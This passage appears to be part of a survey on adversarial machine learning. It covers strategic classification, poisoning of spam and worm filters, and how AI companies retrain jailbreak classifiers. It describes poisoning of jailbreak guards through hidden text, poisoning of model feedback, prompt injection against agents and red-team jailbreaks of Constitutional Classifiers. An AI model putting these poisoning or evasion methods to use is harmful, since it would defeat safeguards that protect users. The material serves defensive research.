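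Similar guarantees exist for linear classifiers with many features. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) reports that the number of mistakes made by one such learner, the Strategic Perceptron, depends on the gap between the two classes before people alter their inputs and on how far they can alter them. *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (2024) extends these results to other ways of measuring alterations. It also presents algorithms guaranteed to converge to the linear rule with the widest gap on either side.

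A classifier that only memorises attacks has a much harder task. Suppose inputs have ten features, each between 0 and 1, and each patch covers a cube of side 0.2 in this ten-dimensional space. One patch covers about a ten-millionth of the space, so covering all of it takes at least

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

patches. At one patch an hour, that is more than 1,100 years. Even this assumes that the patches fit together without overlapping. If the operator centres each patch on the evasion that prompted it, an attacker who spaces evasions slightly more than 0.1 apart can fit in ten along each feature, or ten billion altogether.

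Few real blind spots fill the whole space. If only three of the ten features matter to the attacker, 125 well-placed patches are enough. The operator therefore gains far more by working out which features matter, or by using a rule that generalises from each attack, than by patching faster.

A mistake bound, even a low one, limits how many errors a filter makes but not when it makes them. A filter with a bound of ten errors may make three and then none for a year because nobody is probing it. Its rule may still be wrong for inputs that nobody has sent, and an attacker who finds those inputs can save them until evading the filter is more valuable.

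### When the alteration hides the original

The halving algorithm assumes that the correct label depends only on the input that the classifier sees. But a spammer's message is still spam after the spammer has rewritten it to look like a newsletter, and an honest sender may write exactly the same words. Research on strategic classification deals with this problem. Its usual example is a loan applicant who opens or closes credit cards to look more creditworthy. (This literature calls the decision that applicants want "positive", the reverse of the usage here.)

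Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2023), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, assume that the operator knows which alterations are possible. Δ is the largest number of alternative versions open to any sender. The operator publishes a rule, and each sender switches to a version that gets through, if there is one. The operator sees only the submitted version and, afterwards, the sender's true label.

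Under these conditions the halving algorithm can err in every round. Suppose an honest sender could word a message in any of ten alternative ways, and each of ten candidate rules accepts a different one of these wordings and nothing else. Under any single rule, the sender would switch to the accepted wording and get through. But only one rule accepts each wording, so a majority vote blocks them all. The sender therefore has no reason to change the message, sends the original and gets blocked. Since every candidate rule would have treated this sender correctly, the operator can't delete any of them, and the same thing happens in the next round.

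Ahmadi and colleagues' solution is to let an input through if at least a fraction 1/(Δ + 2) of the remaining rules would. When a bad input gets through, the operator deletes all the rules that accepted it, which is at least that fraction. When the filter blocks an honest sender, none of the sender's Δ + 1 possible versions can have had enough votes. At least 1/(Δ + 2) of the rules must therefore have rejected every version, and the operator deletes those. Either way the list shrinks, so the number of errors is at most

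(Δ + 2) · ln|H|

where |H| is the number of candidate rules. With 1,024 rules and ten alternatives, that is 12 × 6.93, or 83 errors instead of ten. They also proved that in the worst case any method that doesn't use randomness makes at least Δ − 1. *Strategic Littlestone Dimension* (2024) goes further and studies the lowest number of errors that any such method can guarantee for a given set of rules and alterations.

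These bounds hold only if one of the candidate rules makes no errors. If the best candidate would make 20 errors, Ahmadi and colleagues' bound for the example rises from 83 errors to 878.

The other assumptions also fit spam poorly. A spammer who can add any one of 1,000 words has at least 1,000 alternatives, which raises the bound for 1,024 candidate rules, one of them perfect, to about 6,900 errors. If the spammer can add up to two words, the bound is about 3.5 million, and the spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' experiments could add 20. The operator also may not know all the possible alterations. In that case, the worst-case number of errors grows in proportion to the number of rules, according to an earlier proof cited in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026). *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (2023)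 points out that the operator could do about as well by using each rule until it fails. With 1,024 rules, that means up to 1,023 errors.

### Randomness and secrecy

Hutton and colleagues also asked whether an operator can do better by acting at random. In their method for a finite list of rules, the operator lets everything through in some randomly chosen rounds. Nobody then has a reason to alter anything, so the operator sees an original input and can delete every rule that would have handled its sender wrongly. In the other rounds, the operator uses a rule picked at random from those that remain. If p is the probability of letting everything through, the expected number of errors in T rounds is at most

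pT + ((1 − p)/p) · ln|H|

With 1,024 rules and 100 rounds, the operator should let everything through about 26% of the time, and the bound is about 46 errors. That is lower than the bound of 83 for the older method, which doesn't use randomness, but beyond about 290 rounds the older method has the lower bound. Hutton and colleagues proved that in long contests the worst-case number of errors grows in proportion to Δ even with randomness.

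For a spam filter, this method would do more harm than good, because the filter would deliberately let everything through a quarter of the time. The method also assumes that senders know the filter is open before they write. Spammers who don't know will still disguise their messages, so the operator will learn much less.

Randomness is more useful when none of the rules is perfect. Hutton and colleagues' method for this case has regret of the order of √(T · ln|H|), the same rate as when nobody alters anything. For 1,024 rules and a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, that is about 2,600 errors, compared with about 67,000 for one of Ahmadi and colleagues' earlier methods.

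Both sets of results depend on how much the operator reveals. Ahmadi and colleagues found that an operator who picks a rule at random does better to reveal it before senders respond than to keep it hidden. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies an operator who hides the current rule from senders who know the past ones. The senders respond to an average of past rules, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one after it. In the worst case, secrecy multiplies the operator's errors by 1/(1 − γ) or by the number of different originals that senders could alter to look the same. The first factor is ten if γ is 0.9.

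If senders know the rule, the operator can infer that a blocked input is an original, because a sender who could have altered it to get through would have done so. But senders who guess the rule wrongly may alter an input and still get blocked. The operator then can't tell what the original was, and so can't tell which rules to delete.

This doesn't make secrecy a mistake for a spam filter. The spammer in the earlier examples needs hundreds or thousands of queries because the rule is secret, whereas Shao and colleagues' senders see the past rules without querying. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (2026) shows that when a classifier can decline to answer, the best place to decline depends on whether attackers already know the boundary. If they do, the operator does best to decline close to it, where disguised inputs end up. If they are still looking for it, declining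 there is the worst choice, because each refusal reveals that the boundary is near and helps them carry out a binary search.

The number of queries needed to reconstruct the boundary with an error of ε then grows as log(1/ε). If the operator instead declines queries at a fixed rate, it grows as 1/ε. For an error of 0.001, these are roughly 7 and 1,000, ignoring constant factors. In a long contest, an attacker may begin by searching and end up knowing the boundary, so a refusal policy that works early on may be wrong later.

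### Can reacting be as good as planning?

Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) proved in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* that a defender who learns from past attacks can do almost as well as the best fixed defence, even one chosen with full knowledge of the system. This result challenges a common view among security advisers that reacting to attacks is inferior to preventing them.

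In one model, a company's network is a map of the steps an attacker can take towards something valuable. In each round, the defender divides a fixed budget among the steps, and the attacker sees the division and chooses a route. Spending on a step makes it more expensive for the attacker to use. The defender starts without the map, learns of each step only when an attacker uses it, and gradually shifts money towards the steps that attackers use most.

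The defender has to shift the budget gradually. Suppose a building has two equally exposed doors. If the defender always moves the whole budget to the door attacked last, the attacker can alternate between the doors and never pay anything. An even split would cost the attacker half the budget every time. Barth and colleagues' method takes all earlier attacks into account, so it stays close to an even split against this attacker.

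Let B be the budget, |E| the number of steps on the map and c a measure of how easy the steps are to defend on average. The attacker's average profit over T rounds is higher than it would have been against the best fixed defence by at most

B · √(ln|E| / 2T) + B · (ln|E| + c)/T

With 1,000 steps and c = 1, the difference is at most 6.7% of the budget after 1,000 attacks and 1.9% after 10,000. Barth and colleagues prove a similar result for attackers who care about their return on each dollar spent, but it can take far more attacks to apply. For a map of 100 equally exposed steps, ten of them open to an attacker from the start, their formula guarantees that the attacker's return is within 10% of the return against the best fixed defence only after about 4.7 million attacks.

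A defender who reacts to attacks can also do better than one who plans ahead. Suppose 100 doors look alike and only one leads to anything valuable. A planner who doesn't know which door that is has to spread the budget over all of them, and the attacker's return is then 100 times what it would be against a planner who knew. A reactive defender learns from the attacks which door to spend the budget on.

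The proof assumes that the defender can survive each attack, sees every one and can reallocate its budget without penalty, although many evasions of real classifiers go unnoticed. In the model, the defender's spending makes an attack more expensive but never impossible. Barth and colleagues deliberately leave out contests in which a patch either stops an attack or doesn't, such as the one between a spammer and a filter. Their model also has no false positives. For classifiers, the result is better evidence for retraining on all past attacks, not just the latest, than for how well the retrained classifier will perform.

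Nelson describes a repeated game that is closer to filtering. The operator runs several classifiers, called experts, and combines their labels in a weighted vote. The experts may use different features or training methods. After each round, the operator learns the true label and adjusts the weights according to how well each expert has done. Over time, the combination can do almost as well as the best expert, even though the operator doesn't know in advance which expert will be best. An attacker has to find evasions that work against the whole set, and an operator who discovers a new blind spot can add an expert that covers it.

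But regret only compares the operator's results with the experts', so if one message fools every expert, the operator has no regret even though every copy gets through. Low regret also doesn't guarantee that the contest will settle, and the one between Dalvi and colleagues' filter and spammer never did. In simulations by Roussillon and Loiseau, the defender's strategy did move steadily towards the optimal one, although their regret guarantee doesn't imply this.

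### Training attacker and defender against each other

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues studied this contest experimentally, in what they call Adversarial Markov Games. Both sides use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn rewards. The defender controls only the answers to queries, while the classifier's decision rule stays fixed. The experiments therefore concern misdirecting queries and leave Nelson and colleagues' question about retraining open.

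The attacker tries to make the classifier give a picture a particular wrong label with as little visible change as possible. At each turn, the defender receives either one of the attacker's queries or an ordinary picture, with equal probability, and isn't told which. It can answer truthfully or give the classifier's second choice. It decides by comparing the picture with the last query it judged suspicious, and learns by trial and error how much similarity to tolerate. It is rewarded for catching the attacker's queries and penalised for misleading ordinary users. The attacker is rewarded for shrinking the change. It learns how to tune its search and, in the harder contests, how to make its queries look less alike.

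Tsingenopoulos and colleagues trained the attacker and defender in turn, each against the other's best strategy so far, and then both at once. They used two standard attacks: one searches partly at random, and the other follows the classifier's boundary. The table shows the share of 100 test contests on small photographs in which the attacker shrank the change to the image below a set size within 5,000 queries.

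| Contest | Random search succeeds | Boundary-following attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attack, truthful answers | 5% | 100% |
| Trained attack, truthful answers | 100% | 100% |
| Standard attack, untrained defence | 0% | 7% |
| Trained attack, untrained defence | 93% | 85% |
| Standard attack, trained defence | 0% | 0% |
| Attack retrained against that defence | 30% | 2% |
| Defence retrained against that attack | 0% | 0% |
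| Both learning at once, best result for attacker | 5% | 23% |
| Both learning at once, best result for defender | 0% | 1% |

The untrained defence looked almost perfect until the attacker trained against it. This is the main evidence for Tsingenopoulos and colleagues' conclusion that controlling the classifier's answers is necessary but insufficient. It is insufficient because the attacker can learn how an unchanging defence behaves. They call it necessary because training the classifier on altered pictures beforehand wasn't enough. When that classifier answered truthfully, both trained attacks still succeeded every time. The training also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 91.7% to 87.8%, whereas controlling the answers never reduced it by more than about half a percentage point.

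The results on handwritten digits were less favourable to the defender. Attacks retrained against the trained defence succeeded 39% and 36% of the time. When both sides were learning, the boundary-following attack still succeeded at best 36% of the time.

Training against one attack didn't always protect against another. The boundary-following attack, using the 2023 method that got past Blacklight (the detector that compares fingerprints of pictures), succeeded in 50% of contests on photographs against a defence trained on other attacks. After the defence retrained against the 2023 method, the attack succeeded in 5%. Blacklight itself, which doesn't adapt, let through 98% and 78% of Tsingenopoulos and colleagues' own trained attacks.

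Success rates swung as the two sides took turns and then levelled off, which Tsingenopoulos and colleagues interpret as a sign of an equilibrium for each attack and set of pictures. They acknowledge that no theory guarantees convergence when both sides learn at once, and they allowed only one attack at a time. The 5,000-query limit also favours the defender. When they gave trained attackers more queries, the changes to the pictures kept getting smaller, so an attacker with more queries would probably succeed more often than the table shows.

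## Can an attacker exploit the retraining itself?

An operator who retrains on attacks lets attackers write part of the training data. If a spam filter learns from every message that users report, a spammer can send messages just to get them reported. These messages contain words that legitimate senders use, and once the filter associates those words with spam, it blocks legitimate mail. This poisoning works even if every label is correct, because the spammer's messages really are spam.

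### How a legitimate word becomes a sign of spam

Nelson studied the problem in SpamBayes, which counts how many spam and legitimate training messages contain each word. Let s of the S spam messages and h of the H legitimate messages contain a certain word. The word's spam score is then

(s/S) / (s/S + h/H)

A score near 1 suggests spam and a score near 0 suggests legitimate mail. The filter moves the scores of rare words slightly towards 0.5, ignores words that score between 0.4 and 0.6, and combines up to 150 of the rest into a score for the whole message. By default, it labels a message legitimate if that score is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

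Suppose the filter has trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and an attacker then adds 101 spam messages, each containing all three words in the table. The counts are invented, and the scores include the adjustment for rare words.

| Word | Legitimate messages with the word | Spam with the word, before and after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| thanks | 1,000 | 200, then 301 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
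| seminar | 100 | 5, then 106 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| timetable | 20 | 1, then 102 | 0.07 | 0.83 |

The word "thanks" is so common that its score hardly changes. "Seminar" used to be good evidence that a message was legitimate, but the filter now ignores it, and "timetable" has become a sign of spam. Most legitimate messages contain several words like "seminar" and "timetable", so an attacker who covers a large enough vocabulary can get almost anybody's mail blocked.

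### The SpamBayes experiments

Nelson tested this on 10,000 training messages, half of them spam, from a public collection based on the Enron emails. Each attack message contained an entire word list. The table shows how much legitimate mail the filter misclassified after training on 101 attack messages, about 1% of the training set.

| Words in each attack message | Legitimate mail misclassified |
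|---|---|
| Every word the filter could meet (a theoretical limit) | 96% |
| The 90,000 most common words in Usenet discussions | 37% |
| The 25,000 most common words in Usenet discussions | 19% |
| About 98,600 words from an English dictionary | 18% |

The Usenet lists worked better for their size because they include slang and common misspellings. Even an 18% error rate makes the filter not worth keeping.

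The 1% figure understates how much text the attacker has to send, because the messages are very long. About 200 messages based on the shorter Usenet list contain 1.8 times as many words as the whole original training set. An operator could refuse to train on very long messages, but the attacker could then split the list across more, shorter messages. With a limit of 5,000 words per message, the attacker would need 505 messages instead of 101.

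In a second attack, the attacker tries to block one message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, and guesses some of the words it will contain. When the attacker guessed half of them and sent 101 messages, the filter labelled the target spam or unsure more than 90% of the time. This attack doesn't need large word lists, and the victim may never notice it because it hardly affects other mail.

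Poisoning can also let spam through. Nelson wrote messages that read like ordinary mail but had the technical headers of a particular spammer, and assumed that users would label them as legitimate. When these messages made up about 1% of the training set, the filter let through or marked as unsure more than 80% of that spammer's later spam, up from about 10%. This attack depends on users' mistakes, so it is less of a threat where people label carefully.

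There is some evidence of such attacks outside the laboratory. Nelson reproduces emails that colleagues received, which consist of rare words with no sales pitch and look much like dictionary attacks. Far too few arrived to poison a large provider's filter, and the senders may have had another purpose.

### Red herrings and allergy attacks

A spammer can also plant a false clue by putting the same made-up phrase in every message of a campaign. A filter that retrains on the campaign may come to rely on the phrase, and the spammer then leaves it out. Newsome, Karp and Song, in *Paragraph* (2006), called this a red-herring attack. They studied it on Polygraph, a system that writes signatures for worms, programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer. A signature is a short rule for recognising an attack. One version lists every feature that all known samples of a worm share, and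 blocks only traffic that has all of them.

If the worm carries 400 red herrings, all 400 end up in the signature. The attacker drops one, and the worm gets through until the system captures a new sample and removes that feature from the signature. Then the attacker drops the next. The learner eventually reaches the right rule, after 400 corrections.

Newsome and colleagues calculated the effect of this delay on the spread of a worm that could infect a million computers. Without red herrings, the system stopped the worm after about 5,000 infections, or 0.5%, but with them the worm infected 330,000 computers. They generously assumed that every new signature reached all computers instantly.

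Other learners resist the attack. One version of Polygraph adds up evidence, as SpamBayes does, and its safety depends on where the operator sets the threshold. For example, legitimate traffic might score at most 5, while the features the worm can't do without score 8 and the red herrings add 12. A threshold of 20 is just low enough to catch the known samples, but a worm without the red herrings scores only 8 and gets through. A threshold just above 5 would catch that worm too.

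Even this learner fails if the extra features also occur together in a small share of legitimate traffic. Newsome and colleagues give the example of spam that borrows the wording of job offers. The operator must either block some real job offers or let the spam in. Collecting more samples of the spam doesn't help. A careful user might hesitate to report such a message, for fear of losing a real offer later.

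Allergy attacks make an automatic system write signatures against harmless traffic. Barreno and colleagues describe one that Chung and Mok devised against Autograph, another system that writes worm signatures. Autograph first flags computers that behave as if infected, such as those that scan the network, and then turns patterns in their traffic into blocking rules. The attacker's computer scans the network to get flagged, then sends traffic that resembles ordinary requests to the site the attacker wants to cut off. Autograph responds with a rule that blocks everyone's ordinary requests to that site.

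### Do trustworthy labels help?

Accurate labels stop the allergy attack, because the traffic that Autograph learns from in this attack is not a worm. An operator can get such labels for worms by running each sample on a monitored computer and checking whether it takes control. This is too slow to do for all traffic but feasible for training samples. Labels from people who read each message would likewise stop attackers from passing spam off as legitimate.

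Red herrings and dictionary attacks work even when every label is correct, so the operator needs to know why an input is harmful to defend against them. Monitoring can help here too, by showing which parts of a worm cause the break-in so that the signature can leave out the rest. Spam has no equivalent test, but a person could mark the sales pitch or the link and have the filter learn only from that.

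An attacker can also exploit the way an operator chooses inputs to label. Some operators send reviewers only the inputs that the classifier is least sure about, so an attacker can predict what kind of input will get a label. In *Adversarial Learning: A Critical Review and Active Learning Study* (2017), Miller, Hu and colleagues found that such inputs can damage a classifier even when reviewers label them correctly. Choosing inputs for review in several ways defeated the attack without slowing learning much. They also suggested a third label, "unknown", for messages that resemble neither legitimate mail nor previous spam. A message containing 25,000 unrelated words would fit this label, and the filter would not train on it.

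### Checking each update before using it

Nelson's main defence, "reject on negative impact", measures how each new message affects the filter. The operator trains one classifier with the message and one without it, then tests both on a quiz set of messages with known labels. If the message lowers accuracy much more than ordinary messages do, the operator leaves it out of the training data. In the experiments, each comparison used 100 training and 100 quiz messages, and Nelson averaged three comparisons. The cut-off was three standard deviations below the median effect of a sample of trusted messages.

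The defence rejected every dictionary attack message, but it also wrongly rejected about 3% of ordinary messages. When the defence was used without an attack, the share of legitimate mail labelled correctly fell from 98% to 95%, while the share of spam caught rose from 80% to 87%, perhaps because training on some ordinary messages does the filter more harm than good.

It did much less against the attack on a single message:

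| Share of the target's words that the attacker guessed | Target labelled legitimate without the defence | Target labelled legitimate with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 6% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

The difference arises because a dictionary attack harms almost all mail, including the quiz messages, while an attack on one bid harms only messages that resemble it. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) describes such focused attacks as a persistent challenge. An operator who knows which mail matters most could add examples of it to the quiz set, but this protects only the messages that the operator thinks of.

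Checking every message separately is also slow. With three comparisons each, 1,000 new messages require at least 3,000 extra rounds of training. *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks* (Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger, 2021) proposes a faster check. The operator trains the classifier on everything, runs it on the same training data, discards the examples whose given label gets a very low probability, and repeats. On seven small data sets with up to 10% poison, this made at most half as many errors as earlier methods. But the poison in these tests had false labels, so the results are only weak evidence of how well the method handles correctly labelled poison.

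Both checks have a more basic drawback for active defence, because they will reject some of the evasions that the retraining was meant to fix. Müller and colleagues' check cannot distinguish a newly discovered evasion from a legitimate input with the wrong label. Nelson similarly warns that "reject on negative impact" may throw out a new type of spam because it resembles legitimate mail. An operator who uses either check should therefore have a person review the rejected examples.

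The operator also has to keep the quiz data clean and current. Old data may lack today's legitimate traffic, so a rule can pass the quiz and still block a newly popular website. Recent data may contain the attacker's own inputs, and even a few can do damage. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies small classifiers that detect harmful prompts from the internal state of a language model. When the model changes, their scores shift, and in the worst case the false-positive rate rose from 1% to 15%. Setting a new threshold on 1,000 harmless prompts brought the rate back to its target. But when 1% of those 1,000 prompts were harmful, the classifiers caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts.

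To get a false-positive rate of 1%, the operator sets the threshold so that only ten of the 1,000 prompts score above it. If the ten highest scores belong to harmful prompts, the threshold ends up in the range where harmful prompts score, and nearly every other harmful prompt falls below it. A person who read the 20 highest-scoring prompts before the operator moved the threshold would probably notice the harmful ones.

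### Limiting the influence of any one source

In the example with three words, suppose that all 101 attack messages come from one sender and that the filter learns from at most five messages per sender. "Timetable" then occurs in six spam messages instead of 102, and its score rises only from 0.07 to 0.24. The attacker needs 21 senders to get the full effect. Like an account ban, the limit is weaker when new identities are easier to get. It also slows the filter's learning when a real spam campaign comes from one address.

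An operator can instead choose a learning method that a small share of the data can't push very far. According to a 1993 proof by Kearns and Li, which Barreno and colleagues summarise, an attacker who controls a share β of the training examples can in general stop a learner from reaching an error rate of ε if

β ≥ ε/(1 + ε)

An attacker who controls 1% of the training examples can keep the classifier's error rate from falling below about 1%. Some kinds of learner can get down to roughly that rate. SpamBayes misclassified 96% of legitimate mail, which is far higher, so most of the damage came from the way it counts words and from the enormous size of the attack messages.

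Nelson made a similar change to a detector that flags unusual surges in network traffic and relearns what is normal every week. An attacker who plans to flood the network can first add extra traffic along the same route, so the detector learns to treat large swings there as normal. When the extra traffic grew by 5% or 15% a week, the detector missed many more floods within a few weeks. Slower growth took longer but was harder to notice. The change replaced the detector's measure of variation with one based on medians, which a few extreme values hardly affect. The new version resisted poisoning much better and did almost as well as the old one without poisoning.

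Gradual poisoning can also get past the checks on updates. If an operator accepts any update that adds no more than 0.1 percentage points of false positives, 50 weekly updates can add five points without failing the test. The operator should compare each new version with a fixed early one as well as with last week's.

### Modelling spam as several groups

A simple word-counting filter treats all spam as one group, so poison changes its picture of every spam message. Miller, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks*, let the filter divide spam into two groups, each with its own word frequencies. The probability of a message x, given that it is spam, becomes

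P(x | spam) = β₁ · P₁(x) + β₂ · P₂(x)

where β₁ and β₂ are the groups' shares of all spam. The program starts one group from the known spam and the other from messages that look legitimate. It then alternates between assigning messages to groups and recalculating each group's word frequencies. A statistical test decides whether the data justify a second group at all. If most of a group's messages look more like legitimate mail than spam, the operator discards that group.

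In the three-word example, "timetable" occurs in 2% of all spam after the attack, five times its rate in legitimate mail. Once the 101 attack messages have their own group, the word occurs in 0.02% of the remaining spam, the same rate as before the attack.

Miller and colleagues trained filters on about 8,000 spam and 8,000 legitimate messages, then added as many as 100,000 attack messages made of words typical of legitimate mail. The ordinary filter's accuracy fell rapidly beyond 20,000 attack messages, while the two-group filter's stayed at about 90% throughout. The two-group filter also did much better under heavy attack when the attack messages were in the original training data. Nelson's defence is impractical in that case because the operator has no clean filter to start from.

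Unlike Nelson's attacks, these used messages of normal length, and they needed more than twice as many of them as there were real spam messages to do serious harm. The experiment shows that grouping works against large numbers of poisoned messages, but not how well it would work against 101 giant messages or an attack on one bid. Discarding the group that looks legitimate could also discard real evasions. Miller and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that spam changes over time for innocent reasons, and suggest adding another group for the change. They expect poison to look more like legitimate mail than new spam does, but an evasion written to resemble a newsletter would not fit that pattern.

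### Poisoning systems that learn from users

Newer systems retrain faster and on fewer examples, which gives each example more weight. In 2024, Peng and colleagues proposed Rapid Response, a method for classifiers that block jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round an AI model's safeguards. When a new jailbreak gets through, a language model writes variants of it, and the classifier retrains on them. Huang, Chang and colleagues found in *Rapid Poison* (2026) that an attacker can influence these variants by hiding text in the jailbreak. The attacker does not control the labels or the harmless training examples.

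Eighteen poisoned jailbreaks were enough to poison about 1% of the 6,000-example training set. Huang and colleagues could choose which harmless requests the classifier would block. In one test it blocked every multiple-choice question, and in another it blocked 98% of questions about professional law. Across five targeted subjects, it blocked 78% of harmless questions on average, compared with 5% on other subjects and almost none without poisoning. A test on general traffic can easily miss such a narrow failure, just as Nelson's quiz set missed the attack on one bid.

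Attackers could also create a blind spot. After a different kind of poisoning, the classifier missed up to 96% of harmful requests that contained a feature the attacker had chosen. This is worse than an ordinary evasion because the operator's own retraining created the blind spot.

Huang and colleagues tried two defences. A language model that screened incoming jailbreaks missed 10% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean ones. At that rate, an attacker would need to submit about 175 poisoned jailbreaks to get 18 through, and the screen would flag the other 157. Using a variant-writing model trained to ignore hidden instructions worked better and cut the false positives on law questions from 98% to zero. However, they did not adapt the attack to this defence, and other researchers have found ways to get past the same model.

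Huang and colleagues conclude that such a system can't combine fast adaptation, good generalisation and resistance to poisoning. Their experiments show that these aims conflict but don't prove that the conflict is unavoidable. The success of the second defence suggests that part of the problem lies in how the variants are produced. Waiting for a person to review each new jailbreak would make the system safer but somewhat slower to adapt.

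Attackers can also exploit user ratings. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that a single user with no special access could change the behaviour of a language model that learns from upvotes and downvotes. The model could then repeat invented facts and false financial news, or write less secure code, for every user. These models generate text rather than filter it, but a classifier that learned from the "not spam" button would have the same weakness if there were no limit on how much one person's clicks could influence it.

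Some researchers are trying to replace tests against known attacks with guarantees. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) presents a method for certifying how well a learner withstands an attacker who adjusts the poison as the learner updates. It includes a test on a linear model that learns from people's ratings how helpful an answer is. This model is much simpler than the 12-billion-parameter classifier that Huang and colleagues poisoned.

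## How do AI companies update the classifiers that guard their models?

AI companies train language models such as Claude and ChatGPT to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks that get around this training. The companies therefore add separate safety classifiers. One may check each request before the model answers it, and another may check the answer while the model is still writing. If either classifier flags the text, the user gets a refusal or the answer stops partway.

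A jailbreak that gets past these classifiers is an evasive instance, like a disguised spam message. A spammer only has to get the message delivered, but a jailbreaker also needs the model to understand the disguised request and answer it well. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, measured how jailbreaks affected Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions. The model got 74% right when asked plainly, but only 49% and 32% under two kinds of jailbreak. The attacker loses accuracy much as a spammer loses part of the sales pitch. The gap between the two jailbreaks suggests that attackers may find others that reduce accuracy less.

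AI agents face a different attack, called prompt injection. An agent reads emails, documents and web pages while it works for a user, and an attacker can hide instructions in them, for example to forward the user's private mail. The user is the victim, and the defence has to distinguish the user's requests from instructions in the data. Classifiers can help, but OpenAI and Google have also retrained the agent's own model to ignore planted instructions.

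### From one jailbreak to a thousand training examples

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested active defence against jailbreaks in *Rapid Response*. They assumed that a company can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, for instance through a slow review of past conversations, but has only one or a few examples of it. For each of six jailbreak methods, a language model then tried 1,000 times to write variants of it about other forbidden subjects.

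They compared five ways of using the results. The first retrained the guard, a language model that checks requests, on the examples and variants together with ordinary requests. The second trained a much simpler classifier on numerical summaries of the text. In the third, a language model wrote text patterns for a program to block. The fourth showed the guard the five known attacks most similar to each request it checked, and the fifth added protective wording to each request.

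Retraining the guard worked best. With one observed example of each method, it reduced the success of new attacks by the same methods by 99.6%, averaged over three language models. Peng and colleagues also tested variations of the six methods that were new to the guard, and retraining reduced their success by 93.6%. Text patterns cut the success of familiar attacks to less than a fifteenth of its earlier level, but they lost much more of their effect against altered attacks than retraining did.

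Most of the improvement came from the variants. When the guard was retrained on the observed examples alone, about 12% of attacks succeeded, counting familiar and altered ones together. Adding 1,000 attempts at variants per method cut this to 1.3%. The quality of the model that wrote the variants mattered less, although using the strongest model tested still led to about 40% fewer successful attacks than using the weakest.

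False positives barely rose, because Peng and colleagues adjusted the guard's threshold to keep its refusal rate the same. They note that this result may make the method look better than it is, since they retrained the guard on ordinary requests from the same collection they used to measure refusals.

The 93.6% figure measures how well the guard handles changes to known methods, which is much easier than stopping a new kind of jailbreak. The test attacks were also a fixed set, and Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know about the system might exploit its particular features. Huang and colleagues later did this by poisoning the variants, as described in the previous section.

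Because retraining comes after the first successful attack, Peng and colleagues think it suits misuse that takes many exchanges with the model, where a company can step in before much harm is done. Retraining alone would be inadequate if a single answer could cause a disaster.

### Retraining from written rules

Three of the researchers behind *Rapid Response* went on to work on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which learn mainly from artificial examples. The process starts with a "constitution", a list of what the model may and may not help with. In the example given in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not. Training then goes as follows:

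1. A language model writes requests and answers for every category on the list, harmless as well as harmful.
2. Programs translate and rephrase these examples, and disguise some of them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model invents further attacks.
3. The company trains the classifiers on the results, together with ordinary requests.
4. It sets the thresholds so that the classifiers catch as many jailbreaks as possible without exceeding a chosen false-positive rate.

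To cover a new danger or a new jailbreak, the company can change the list or the disguises and retrain the classifier. This combines active defence with advance patching, since the training data includes many attacks that nobody has yet tried on the classifier.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) paid people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months, and nobody found one. No report got more than five answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a real service.

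One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first. The classifier had flagged the answers, but a software fault let the model keep sending text for a while afterwards. Retraining would not have fixed this, because the classifier's decision was already correct.

An improved version of the classifiers, trained on a list about chemical weapons, needed less computing power and refused far fewer requests. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks, which succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Running the classifiers increased the computing power needed by 23.7%.

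In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days. Four people then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal.

Anthropic deliberately left the classifiers unchanged all week, so participants had the fixed target that the theory of evasion assumes. Unlike a real attacker, they also had an automatic grader that showed when an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic said that in normal use it could look for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, investigate them and update the classifiers if it found a vulnerability.

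The earlier formula R/(R + S), with the same assumptions, gives a rough idea of what such updates could achieve. If a search takes five days, as it did here, and a fix takes one day, attackers have a working jailbreak 17% of the time. That share falls to less than 1% if the fix takes an hour and rises to 86% if it takes a month.

### A cheaper classifier in two stages

Further tests revealed harmful exchanges that classifiers missed when they read only the request or only the answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built a classifier that reads the request and answer together. This made attacks harder but needed 50% more computation than the earlier design.

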